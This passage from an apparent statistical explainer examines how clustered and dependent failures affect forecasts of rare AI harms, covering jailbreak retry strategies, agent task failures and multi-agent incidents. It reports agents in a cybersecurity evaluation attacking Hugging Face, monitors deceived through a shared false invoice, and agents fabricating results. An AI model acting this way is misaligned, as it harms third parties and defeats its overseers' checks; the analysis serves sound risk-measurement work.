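Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each answered test questions in two long conversations, one on reasoning and one on coding. The reasoning conversation had yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, followed by reading questions from RACE-H. The coding conversation had data science problems from DS-1000, followed by Python problems from MBPP. Every new question came with the full conversation history.

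For each conversation, the researchers chose the number of hidden states by how well the model predicted the last 30% of the outcomes. They settled on three states for Claude's reasoning and GPT-5.2's coding. One state, which amounts to independence, was enough for the other two conversations. For Claude's reasoning, the hidden Markov model gave a 95% interval for the success rate about 0.22 wide. The paper plots this estimate against one that assumes independence, and the independent estimate is clearly narrower. It gives both widths as numbers only for simulated data:

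| Simulated outcomes | Width assuming independence | Width with hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 0.024 | 0.162 |
| Independent | 0.026 | 0.146 |

The interval is about six times as wide even when the outcomes are independent. Most of the widening therefore comes from estimating the model's extra states, and a wide interval isn't evidence of dependence. The results for Claude also support this. Shuffling the reasoning outcomes should remove any dependence between neighbors, but the interval became slightly wider, at 0.228.

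The predictions are better evidence, but using three states improved the prediction score by only 0.3% for Claude's reasoning and 1.1% for GPT-5.2's coding, compared with 2.8% in the simulation with strong dependence. The fitted states for Claude are also hard to take literally. Their success rates were 95%, 66% and 16%, and the estimated chances of moving between them imply a long-run success rate of about 69%, while the study's estimate for Claude's next reasoning task was 89%.

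Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues caution that their results are not direct evidence about how context accumulates in real use, because they built the conversations from benchmarks. A user who gets a wrong answer may ask for a correction or change the subject, whereas the next benchmark question is unrelated to the last. The study shows how an analyst could model dependence in a conversation, but not how strong that dependence is in practice.

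### Do correlated errors make long tasks fail more often?

Tasks with several requirements offer another way to measure clustering. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents' reports conflict with the evidence. For example, another agent may report that a software update succeeded when the monitoring screen shows that it failed. Each task has five or six required checks on average, and an agent must pass all of them to pass the task.

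| Model | Checks passed | Tasks passed | Tasks passed if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% | 28.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.0% | 25.2% | 10.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 55.8% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

All 15 models passed more tasks than they would have if their failures had been independent. GPT-6 Astra, for example, failed about 1,090 checks. If those failures had been independent, about 517 tasks would have failed, but only 428 did. A failed task therefore contained 2.6 failed checks on average, rather than the 2.1 expected under independence.

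Lai and colleagues also calculated how much more likely a check is to fail when another check in the same task has failed. For GPT-6 Astra, the ratio was 1.47 over all tasks, but 0.96 on medium-length tasks and 1.01 on the longest ones. They conclude that failures on long tasks come from separate mistakes that add up. The pass rates make this doubtful. GPT-6 Astra's average score on the longest tasks was 58.2%. If checks failed independently and every task had the average number of checks, it would have passed about 5% of these tasks, but it passed 18.6%. Some of the clustering may come from differences in difficulty that task length doesn't capture.

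One behavior can also violate several requirements at once. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on real scientific requests, 94% of the trajectories with fabricated results also had overstated conclusions. Of the trajectories that stopped too early, 68% lacked required files. These percentages indicate dependence only if they are higher than the rates for all trajectories. But when one behavior causes several problems, a log that lists each problem separately will contain more entries than there are independent failures.

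Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that positively correlated errors make agents fail on long tasks more often than independent errors would. They gave ten models 396 tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours. The average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones.

Their baseline treats a long task as four short ones in a row, so a success rate of s on short tasks predicts s⁴ on long tasks. They note that Qwen3 30B did worse than predicted. Applying the same calculation to all ten models gives mixed results, as these three examples show.

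| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted on long tasks, although some of the differences are within the margin of error. On medium tasks, where the prediction is s², six did worse than predicted. How long a task takes a person is also a poor measure of how long it is for an agent. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

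Even a success rate below the baseline would show only that the hazard is higher on long tasks, perhaps because each step is harder, and not that errors are correlated. Khanal and colleagues also cite a rise in the share of GLM-4.5 Air's attempts that ended before the first subtask was complete, from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. That could just as well mean that the longer tasks are harder from the start.

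The effect of correlated errors on the share of error-free trajectories depends on which error rate is held fixed. In the software engineering data from Rahman and colleagues, the chance of a new mistake after a correct step is 3.0%. If that chance is fixed, persistence of mistakes raises the overall error rate from 3.0% to 4.8%, but about 42% of 28-step trajectories are free of errors either way. If the overall rate is fixed at 4.8%, persistence raises the share of error-free trajectories from 25% to 42%.

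Correlation between errors can make tasks fail more often if it adds mistakes that wouldn't otherwise have occurred, or if an agent could have repaired one mistake but not five. When the total number of mistakes is the same, correlation leaves more trajectories with no mistakes. The extremal index describes only the case where the totals are equal, because it compares a dependent sequence with an independent one that has the same marginal failure rate.

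### Dependence between agents

Treating each trajectory as one group accounts for dependence between its steps, but separate agents can also fail together. They may share a model, instructions or a source of information, or one agent may pass its error to another.

The Knight-Leveson test is a standard way for software engineers to check whether separately written programs fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) applies it to programs written by agents. The test uses each program's failure rate to calculate the number of inputs on which at least two programs should fail if their failures are independent. It then measures the difference between the observed and expected numbers in standard deviations.

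If three programs fail independently, each on 1% of a million inputs, at least two should fail together on about 298 inputs, with a standard deviation of 17. If this happened on 1,000 inputs, the excess would be about 41 standard deviations, which would rule out independence. It wouldn't show that the programs influenced one another, because some inputs may be hard for all of them.

When agents do exchange messages, the way they are organized affects how often they succeed despite faulty messages. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment with 29,000 trials that introduced faults into the messages. When the agents worked as equals, 53% of tasks still succeeded, compared with about 3% when they worked in a sequence or a hierarchy. Agents working as equals did better because the correct information could reach them by another path.

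Agents that check each other's work can also share errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite another study, in which a group of AI monitors approved payments. Every reliable way to deceive the group went through a source that the monitors shared, so five monitors that read the same false invoice may offer little more protection than one. A rule that counted independent sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best equally safe rule based on the monitors' votes blocked 7.4%.

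Clusters between agents are larger when failures spread more easily. If each failing agent causes an average of 0.8 further agents to fail, one original failure leads to a cluster of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 failures on average, so θ is 0.2. If each failing agent causes an average of 1 or more further failures, a failure can spread until no agents are left for it to reach, and the mean cluster size then depends on how many agents are in contact.

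### One cluster of about 700 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, organizations that study risks from AI, investigated the incident. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them were in contact with one another, and about 700 took part in the attack, as METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

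An analyst who counts every participating agent as a failure has about 700 failures, but they all belong to one cluster. If the failures were independent, the estimated failure rate would have a relative standard error of about 4%. A single cluster gives almost no precision. If clusters occur independently of one another, observing one is consistent with an expected number of clusters anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6.

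Dividing one cluster by 700 failures gives θ̂ = 0.0014, but this estimate is very unreliable because a single cluster contains no information about how much cluster sizes vary. Even if cluster sizes followed a geometric distribution, an observed size of 700 would be compatible with a mean from about 190 to 28,000. No evidence supports that distribution here, and another could give a different range.

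Selection makes the estimate worse, because people investigated this incident for its size and might not have noticed a single agent misbehaving alone. If there had also been 99 unnoticed clusters of one agent each, the mean cluster size would be about 8 and θ would be 0.125.

The share of agents that took part in the attack also depends on the population chosen. It was about 58% of the agents in contact, but no more than a few percent of all the agents that OpenAI launched. Forecasts for agents that can communicate and agents that can't would need different extremal indices. To estimate either index, an analyst would need many comparable evaluations and a record of every cluster in them, including those in which only one agent misbehaved.

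## What if users adapt or many failures share one cause?

The corrections so far take the marginal failure rate p as given and adjust only the number of queries, from n to θn. They work if the mix of queries stays the same and distant queries are nearly independent. A user who learns from refusals changes the mix, and a faulty model update can affect every query at once. In either case, a forecast with a single θ can be badly wrong.

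### Users who learn from refusals

Suppose a forbidden request has many possible wordings. One wording in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.5 and the others have zero, so a random wording gets a harmful answer 0.5% of the time. A user makes up to 20 attempts, each in a new chat, and follows one of these strategies:

- *Fixed retries:* pick one wording at random and send it every time.
- *Independent rewordings:* pick a new wording at random each time.
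- *Guided search:* use each refusal to choose the next wording better. We assume that this raises the chance of a harmful answer by half a percentage point per attempt, from 0.5% on the first to 10% on the twentieth.

The table gives the chance of at least one harmful answer.

| Strategy | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed retries | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Independent rewordings | 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
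| Guided search | 0.5% | 7.3% | 66% |

With p = 0.5% and 20 attempts, the extremal index that gives the right answer is 0.1 for fixed retries and 1 for independent rewordings. For guided search, it would have to be 3.0 after five attempts and 10.9 after twenty, but an extremal index can't be above 1. Even the union bound, 20 × 0.5% = 10%, is far too low for guided search, because later attempts fail more than 0.5% of the time.

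The correction therefore has to be made to p. If the guided searcher stops at the first harmful answer, the log will contain 14.9 queries and 0.66 failures on average. That is a failure rate of 4.5%, nine times the rate for random wordings. A more skilled or more patient user would have a different rate.

It would also be different for another model. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) writes the risk of a model M as a sum over users U, conversations C and outputs o:

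Risk(M) = Σ P(U) × P(C | U, M) × P(o | C, U, M) × Harm(o)

The probability of a conversation, like the probability of an output, depends on the model M. If a developer trains a model to refuse more often, users will change what they ask, so queries logged with the old model may not represent those the new one will receive.

In their tests of misuse, Jones and colleagues consider only non-adaptive adversaries. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries, sampled independently from the same instruction. No query depends on earlier refusals, so these tests correspond to independent rewordings.

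### Repeated attempts at many requests

Even without learning, the number of attempts matters, because some requests are much easier to get through than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation. They give every harmful request its own chance of success per attempt and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Given a request's chance, its attempts are independent. For large N, the share of requests that withstand N attempts is then about

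[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The power of N comes from the hardest requests. Those that survive N attempts mostly have a success chance below about 1/N, and the beta distribution puts a share proportional to N^(−α) in that range. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts reduce the surviving share by a factor of only 2.5. If all requests were equally hard, the share would fall exponentially.

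To make a forecast, Feng and colleagues try each request n times, estimate α from the numbers of successes, and extend the measured result:

share broken after N attempts = 1 − (1 − share broken after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

They tested this on 159 requests with three attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline that used each request's own observed success rate. The baseline does badly because it treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as perfectly safe.

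The best attack can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that changes the text at random did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but was ahead by the fifteenth. A test with one attempt per request would therefore have misidentified the stronger attack for users who try fifteen times.

The same model shows why an index measured on short series of retries doesn't apply to long ones. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, α = 0.4 and β = 4, so the average attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time. About 74% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts and 89% in 1,000. One over the mean cluster size is therefore 0.74/9.1 = 0.081 for groups of 100 attempts, but 0.89/91 = 0.0098 for groups of 1,000.

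The method's confidence interval is valid only if the beta distribution is approximately right. Feng and colleagues note that the fitted values describe one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so the forecast doesn't cover a guided search. The tests extrapolated by a factor of ten, for attacks that eventually succeeded on most requests, which is very different from forecasting a failure that affects one query in a million.

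### Conversations as random paths

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, include adaptation by treating a whole conversation as one random draw. For each of 68 harmful goals involving chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, they generated 100 related but less harmful queries and linked those with similar meanings. A conversation is a random path through this network. In one version, the path follows the links. In an adaptive version, the choice of the next query also depends on whether the model refused the last one.

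For each goal and each version, they drew 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge whether any answer was catastrophic, and calculated a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a proportion. The queries in a conversation can depend on one another in any way, because the interval requires only that the conversations be independent. The table gives the median lower and upper limits for the cybercrime goals.

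| Model | Path along links | Adaptive path |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12% to 37% | 20% to 47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23% to 51% | 32% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47% to 75% | 54% to 81% |
| Nova Premier | 0.1% to 11% | 0% to 7% |

The adaptive path did better against most models, but the intervals overlap, and it made little difference against several models for the chemical and biological goals.

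Context may matter more than the rule for choosing the next query. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, comparing conversations with the same queries sent one at a time. In 95 of 160 combinations of goal and version, the lower limit on the failure rate for conversations was more than five percentage points above the failure rate for single queries. But a conversation gives the model several chances to fail, so part of this gap would exist even if context had no effect.

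The guarantee applies only to the specified distribution of conversations. A real attacker may use a better strategy, and most real users have no harmful goal. Fifty conversations are also too few to measure rare failures. If none of them is catastrophic, the upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe is still 7.1%, and lowering it to one in a million would take about 3.7 million conversations without a catastrophe. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower limit of a Clopper-Pearson interval is also often zero in practice, because raising it above zero requires an extremely large number of samples when the true probability is small.

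### One cause behind many failures

A prompt that spreads among users can cause failures in thousands of unrelated accounts, and a faulty update can do the same even if the queries don't change. Suppose a provider is about to release an update that has a 1% chance of containing a flaw. The failure rate is one in a million queries (10⁻⁶) with the flaw and one in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰) without it. After the release, queries fail independently at whichever rate applies.

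The average failure rate is 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.99 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1.01 × 10⁻⁸. A billion queries therefore produce about ten failures on average, and a forecast that assumes independence makes at least one failure nearly certain. But the true chance of no failure is

0.01 × e^(−1000) + 0.99 × e^(−0.1) = 0.896

so the chance of at least one is only about 10%. The average of ten comes almost entirely from the flawed update, which would produce about 1,000 failures.

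We can calculate the index that would have given the right answer, −log P(no failure)/(np), with p as the average rate.

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of any failure, assuming independence | True chance | Apparent index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.64% | 0.64 |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.6% | 1.1% | 0.11 |
| 100 million | 1.0 | 64% | 2.0% | 0.020 |
| 1 billion | 10 | over 99.9% | 10.4% | 0.011 |

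An analyst who knew the index for a million queries, 0.64, and applied it to a billion would forecast a 99.8% chance of at least one failure, almost ten times the true probability.

In practice, the analyst couldn't measure the 0.64, because it describes an average over many possible releases and a log comes from only one. Within that log, the queries fail independently at a constant rate, so a good estimator would return a value near 1 whether or not the update is flawed.

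The shared cause violates Leadbetter's condition D(uₙ), which requires distant stretches of the sequence to be nearly independent. The chance that neither half of the billion queries contains a failure is 0.896, but it would be 0.887 if the halves were independent. The difference of 0.009 hardly changes if we leave a gap of 100 million queries between the halves. It is small but important, because it comes from the 1% of cases that contain nearly all the expected failures.

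Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, offer some experimental evidence that shared causes matter for language models. They study average errors in simulated financial markets rather than rare dangerous failures. If the errors of N agents have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term disappears as agents are added, but the second remains and sets a floor on the variance. In a test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, the floor was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. More capable pairs of models had more strongly correlated errors.

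Ross and colleagues then gave all the trading agents in a market the same false commentary, which described the asset's stated value as 25% to 30% too high. With neutral commentary, every trade moved the price toward the true value. With the false commentary, the share of trades that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In markets where language models did all the trading, prices were on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in the baseline. Each condition had only three simulated markets per model, and the researchers leave open whether other domains behave similarly.

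### Sequences that change over time

Some changes are more predictable than a hidden flaw. For example, automated queries may dominate on weekdays and people's own queries at weekends, so failures may cluster differently on different days. The classical theory requires a stationary sequence, but *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (Auld and Papastathopoulos, 2019) extends it to sequences whose dependence changes with time while the distribution of each observation stays the same.

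They give each position i its own local index θᵢ, the limiting probability that no further exceedance follows soon after an exceedance at i. The maximum then depends on the average of these local indices, which they call γ:

P(Mₙ ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(nγ)

Suppose traffic volume is the same every day, and the local index is 0.2 on weekdays and 0.8 at weekends. Then γ = (5 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8)/7 = 0.37.

The gaps between exceedances follow a modified version of the limit law behind the intervals estimator. After an exceedance at position i, the probability that the gap, multiplied by the exceedance rate, is greater than t tends to

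θᵢ × e^(−γt)

The chance that a gap is long depends on the clustering where the gap starts, while the length of a long gap depends on the average clustering of the sequence. An analyst can therefore apply the intervals estimator separately to gaps that start on weekdays and gaps that start at weekends. Each group needs several exceedances, so the analyst has to assume some structure in advance, such as a weekly cycle.

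Auld and Papastathopoulos tested the estimator on Gaussian sequences whose correlation between neighbors rises and falls in a cycle of seven steps. The limiting index is 1 at every step. In sequences of a million observations, with a threshold that 5% of them exceed, nearly all estimates were between 0.51 and 0.55 for the step with the most clustering and between 0.87 and 0.91 for the step with the least. The estimated average was about 0.72 at that threshold and between 0.86 and 0.95 at a threshold that 0.1% of observations exceed. A single index would not have shown the cycle or the change with the threshold.

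Assuming that every observation has the same distribution is a serious limitation here, because failure rates also change. Auld and Papastathopoulos cite Hüsler's 1986 work, which allowed for different distributions and discussed how hard it is to define an extremal index in that case. An analyst can still divide the traffic into periods with a roughly constant failure rate and index, then add up the expected number of clusters from each period.

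For example, suppose five million weekday queries have a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ and an index of 0.2, and two million weekend queries have a rate of 10⁻⁶ and an index of 0.8. The week has 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 expected failures in 0.1 + 1.6 = 1.7 expected clusters, so the chance of at least one failure is 82%. Using the average index over all queries, 0.37, would give 60%, because it gives too little weight to the weekend, when most failures occur.

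This sum works because all the periods happen. For the update with a possible flaw, only one of the two failure rates will apply, so the analyst has to average the chances of no failure under each. Adding the expected clusters in that case would wrongly make a failure look nearly certain.

### Bounding the error from dependence

An analyst can also check whether dependence matters without estimating the extremal index. The Chen-Stein method limits how far the distribution of the number of failures can be from a Poisson distribution. *Two Moments Suffice for Poisson Approximations* (Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon, 1989) gives a form of this limit that often needs only the probabilities of single failures and of pairs of failures. The paper also bounds the error a forecaster makes by assuming independence, measured as the distance between a dependent sequence of yes-or-no outcomes and an independent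 one with the same individual probabilities.

The method works as follows.

1. For each query i, choose a neighborhood of queries whose failures may depend on it, such as all queries from the same user. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) credits Chen with this idea of separating strong dependence from weak.
2. Calculate b₁, the sum of pᵢpⱼ over every query i and every j in its neighborhood, including i itself.
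3. Calculate b₂, the sum of the probabilities that i and j both fail, over the same pairs but without i itself.
4. Let λ be the expected number of failures. If every query is independent of everything outside its neighborhood, then

|P(no failure) − e^(−λ)| ≤ (b₁ + b₂) × (1 − e^(−λ))/λ

If queries also depend weakly on others outside their neighborhoods, the bound has a third term. The individual probabilities can differ, so the method doesn't require a stationary sequence.

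Suppose a million queries come in independent groups of ten, and each query has a one in a million chance of failing, so the expected number of failures, λ, is 1. If one query in a group fails, each of the other nine fails with probability r. Then b₁ is 0.00001, and b₂ is 9r, the average number of other failures in a failed query's group.

| r | Maximum error in the chance of any failure |
|---|---|
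| 0.000001 (independent) | 0.001 percentage points |
| 0.001 | 0.6 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 57 percentage points |

In the first two rows, the developer can use the independence forecast of 63% without worrying about clusters. In the last row, the bound is useless. This row matches the earlier example of identical retries, in which the true chance was 48%.

Applying the method to groups instead of queries solves this problem. Each group then counts as one event if it contains any failure. The groups are independent, so the Poisson forecast gives the correct 48% to within a thousandth of a percentage point. *Poisson Approximation and the Chen-Stein Method* (Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon, 1990) shows how widely the method applies, with examples such as shared birthdays, runs of heads in coin tosses and the maxima of normal variables.

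The grouping doesn't help when failures share a common cause, because every query is then in every other query's neighborhood. The analyst can still apply the bound within each scenario, for example once for the flawed update and once for the normal one.

### Scenarios and updating

To forecast with scenarios, an analyst gives each scenario k a probability wₖ, a failure rate pₖ and an index θₖ. The chance of at least one failure in n queries is then

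Σ wₖ × (1 − e^(−θₖnpₖ))

The weights are often little more than guesses, but how much they matter depends on what is being forecast. Lowering the chance of a flawed update from 1% to 0.1% reduces the chance of any failure in a billion queries only from 10.4% to 9.6%, but it reduces the expected number of failures from 10 to 1.1. Stating the weight lets readers substitute their own.

Data from the deployment can then correct the weights. After a million queries without a failure, the probability that the update is flawed falls from 1% to 0.37%, and the expected number of failures in the next billion queries falls from 10 to 3.8. After five million, these figures are 0.007% and 0.17. A single failure in the first million would instead raise the probability of a flaw to 97% and the expected number of failures to about 970.

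This updating works because the flaw is either present from the start or absent. A clean record is much weaker evidence about a prompt that starts to spread next month, or about a later update. After each change to the model, the analyst should raise the probability of a flaw part of the way back to its original value.

Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring deployments in a similar way. The highest elicitation probability seen so far would show how close the model is to a failure, and new data would refine the forecast. They expect this to make forecasts less vulnerable to distribution shifts. Monitoring would help with gradual change, but a guided search could go from refusals to a harmful answer within minutes.

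An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, so an analyst who checks every day and stops when the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a *confidence sequence*, a set of bounds that hold simultaneously at every sample size, whatever rule the analyst uses to stop.

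That method relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which is too loose for very rare failures. Even a single check would require about 1.5 trillion samples without a failure to bound the failure rate at one in a million with 95% confidence, while the usual calculation for independent queries requires about three million. A developer who monitors rare failures would need a confidence sequence designed for small probabilities, and would have to count groups of related queries rather than single ones.

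### Should a forecast report one index?

A single index is easy to compare between products and to put into a formula. If traffic is stable and clusters are short, an analyst needs only this index and np to forecast the chance of at least one failure. When a log has few failures, one rough index may also be better than a separate index for each regime. Dividing a dozen failures among five regimes, for example, would leave two or three in each, and the separate estimates would be mostly noise.

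The argument against reporting one index is that readers will apply it outside the conditions in which it was measured, and they couldn't detect the error from the number alone. The apparent index for the update fell from 0.64 to 0.011 only because the deployment was longer. The index for retries fell from 0.081 to 0.0098 because users tried more often. Guided search has no valid index.

A reasonable compromise is to report one index per regime, along with the grouping rule, threshold and log length used to estimate it, and to account for shared causes and adaptive attackers separately. For the update, a developer could report a 99% chance that the release is normal and a 1% chance that it is flawed. Over a billion queries, a normal release would have a 9.5% chance of any failure, and a flawed one would have about 1,000 failures. The overall average of ten failures is correct, but a deployment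 would almost never have about ten.

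## Have published forecasts been tested on dependent queries?

The corrections for dependence come from statistical theory, and most of the examples so far are invented. The two studies closest to a real test, by Jones and colleagues and by Angell and colleagues, do not show whether forecasts fail when queries depend on one another. Jones and colleagues used queries that a model wrote independently. Angell and colleagues used groups of paraphrases but split them at random, which removes the effect of the groups.

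### Independently written queries

For each of 19 dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used 100,000 queries that all came from one instruction. It asked for a prompt that would lead another model to reveal the answer but would not itself hint at the answer. The team deleted queries that contained the answer's key word, because an attacker who knows the answer doesn't need to ask for it.

They then split each pool into as many separate pairs of sets as possible, each with an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 queries and a deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, the elicitation probability was the chance that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers.

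For comparison, they made forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the evaluation scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability of the key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
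| Aggregate risk, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned answers | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The last row comes from multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting a shutdown. Each question has only two options, so the probabilities are often already high, which leaves little room for errors of several powers of ten.

For the harmful sentences, the Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The average error fell from 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

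The longest forecasts had few separate trials. A pool of 100,000 queries can be split into nine separate pairs of 1,000 evaluation and 10,000 deployment queries, but only one pair if the deployment has 50,000 or more. The results for 50,000 to 90,000 queries therefore reuse many of the same queries and are not independent evidence.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues used a more realistic measure of harm. For each of 10,000 queries, they sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained the key word. The worst-query forecasts were off by 0.17 powers of ten on average. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47.

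This experiment included a second instruction because it made harmful answers harder to get. The choice of instruction therefore affects the risk, and real attackers would each use their own. If 100 attackers each send 1,000 queries, one attacker's queries may succeed or fail together more often than queries from different attackers. A test that uses a single instruction for both evaluation and deployment can't include this dependence.

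The test of misaligned answers did contain families of related inputs. It used about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), with 35 for each of 2,835 combinations of domain, tone and other attributes. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts would include about 30% of the combinations if the team shuffled the prompts before splitting them, but only about 1% if the team kept them in order. In the second case, the forecasts would apply almost entirely to new combinations. The reported error doesn't separate combinations that were in the evaluation set from new ones.

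### Underestimates as a sign of clustering

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk for the harmful sentences were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Jones and colleagues read both figures as signs of bias because an unbiased method's forecasts should be too low half the time.

With this method, even a perfectly fitted line would be too low about 63% of the time, so the right comparison is 63% rather than 50%. The fitted lines therefore seem to overshoot by more than the comparison with 50% suggests.

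Clustering could produce the same result. With a perfect line and an extremal index of 0.42, forecasts would be too low 34% of the time (1 − e^(−0.42) ≈ 0.34). The queries here were independent, so the cause must be the fitted lines. In a real deployment, an analyst couldn't tell from this percentage alone whether the line was wrong or the queries were clustered.

### Accidental repeats

The aggregate-risk test did contain repeated queries, but only as a side effect of simulating deployments larger than its pool of 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues sampled from the pool at random with replacement, so each query appears five times on average in a deployment of 500,000. They note that this slightly underestimates the aggregate risk for deployments of more than 100,000 queries.

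Clustering causes the underestimate. Five copies of one query give the model five chances to fail, but five new queries could also include a more dangerous one. The size of this effect depends on the elicitation probabilities. The table gives the chance of at least one failure in 500,000 queries, assuming that one query in 100,000 can fail.

| Elicitation probability of a risky query | All queries new | Drawn from a pool of 100,000 | Index of the failures |
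|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 63% | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 4.8% | 0.98 |

The probability of a fixed sentence is usually low, so "slightly" is a reasonable description. The average forecast error also hardly changed, rising from 1.34 powers of ten at 100,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000. This doesn't show that the forecasts stay accurate whenever queries repeat. Copies of a query with a low elicitation probability fail almost independently, so the many repeated queries in this test probably produced few clustered failures.

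### Paraphrases split at random

Angell and colleagues tested their forecast on their 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests. They put a random 30% of the paraphrases in an evaluation set and the rest in a deployment set. They estimated F(u) from the evaluation set and used the independence formula, 1 − F(u)ⁿ.

They plot these forecasts against the results for the deployment set and call the approximation reliable, but give no error score. The test also involves little extrapolation. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, whereas Jones and colleagues made forecasts for deployments up to 900 times as large.

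Nearly every request appears in both sets. The chance that a given request has none of its 25 paraphrases in the evaluation set is about 0.7²⁵, or 0.00013. The chance that at least one of the 309 requests is missing from that set is about 4%, and the average request has 7.5 paraphrases there. Angell and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their design. Their result is evidence that the method can forecast the risk of new wordings of known requests, but it provides little evidence about requests that the evaluation didn't contain.

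A random split also hides clustering within the deployment. If someone draws a deployment at random from a fixed pool of queries, the chance that it includes a high-scoring query depends only on how many such queries the pool has, regardless of how they are divided among requests.

For example, suppose 80 of the 7,725 paraphrases exceed a threshold, eight from each of ten requests. The forecast for 100 queries is 65%. The true chance of at least one exceedance is

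- 65% for 100 paraphrases picked at random
- 12% for four complete families of 25

The forecast is right for the random deployment and about five times too high for the grouped one. An extremal index of 1/8 (one over the number of exceedances in a risky family) would make it right for the grouped deployment too. Only a test that uses whole families could show the difference.

How the paraphrases were made may also affect how strongly they depend on one another. Grok-3 wrote all the paraphrases of a request in a single list, so it could avoid wordings it had already used. Rewording the request independently each time might produce more near-copies.

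### A split by request

To test forecasts for new requests, an analyst could keep all of a request's paraphrases in the same set. The evaluation set would hold about 93 requests (2,325 paraphrases), and the deployment set would hold the other 216 (5,400 paraphrases). The result would depend on how the requests were split, so the analyst would repeat the test with many different splits.

This test would be harder to pass. Suppose every paraphrase of three requests exceeds a threshold and no other paraphrase does. With the original random split, about 1% of the evaluation queries would exceed the threshold, and the forecast would be close to the truth. With a split by request, there is a 34% chance that the evaluation set would contain none of the three requests. The forecast would then be zero, although the deployment set would contain all 75 dangerous paraphrases.

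Splitting by request shows whether the evaluation represents new requests. To test the correction for clustering, the analyst also has to build the deployments from whole families, as in the example with four families, and compare the forecasts 1 − F(u)ⁿ and 1 − F(u)^(nθ).

Even different requests can be related. Two requests in the study concern harming a dog, one by starving it and the other by poisoning it. Splitting by topic would also keep these together, but would leave fewer groups to test.

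### Researchers who state the assumption

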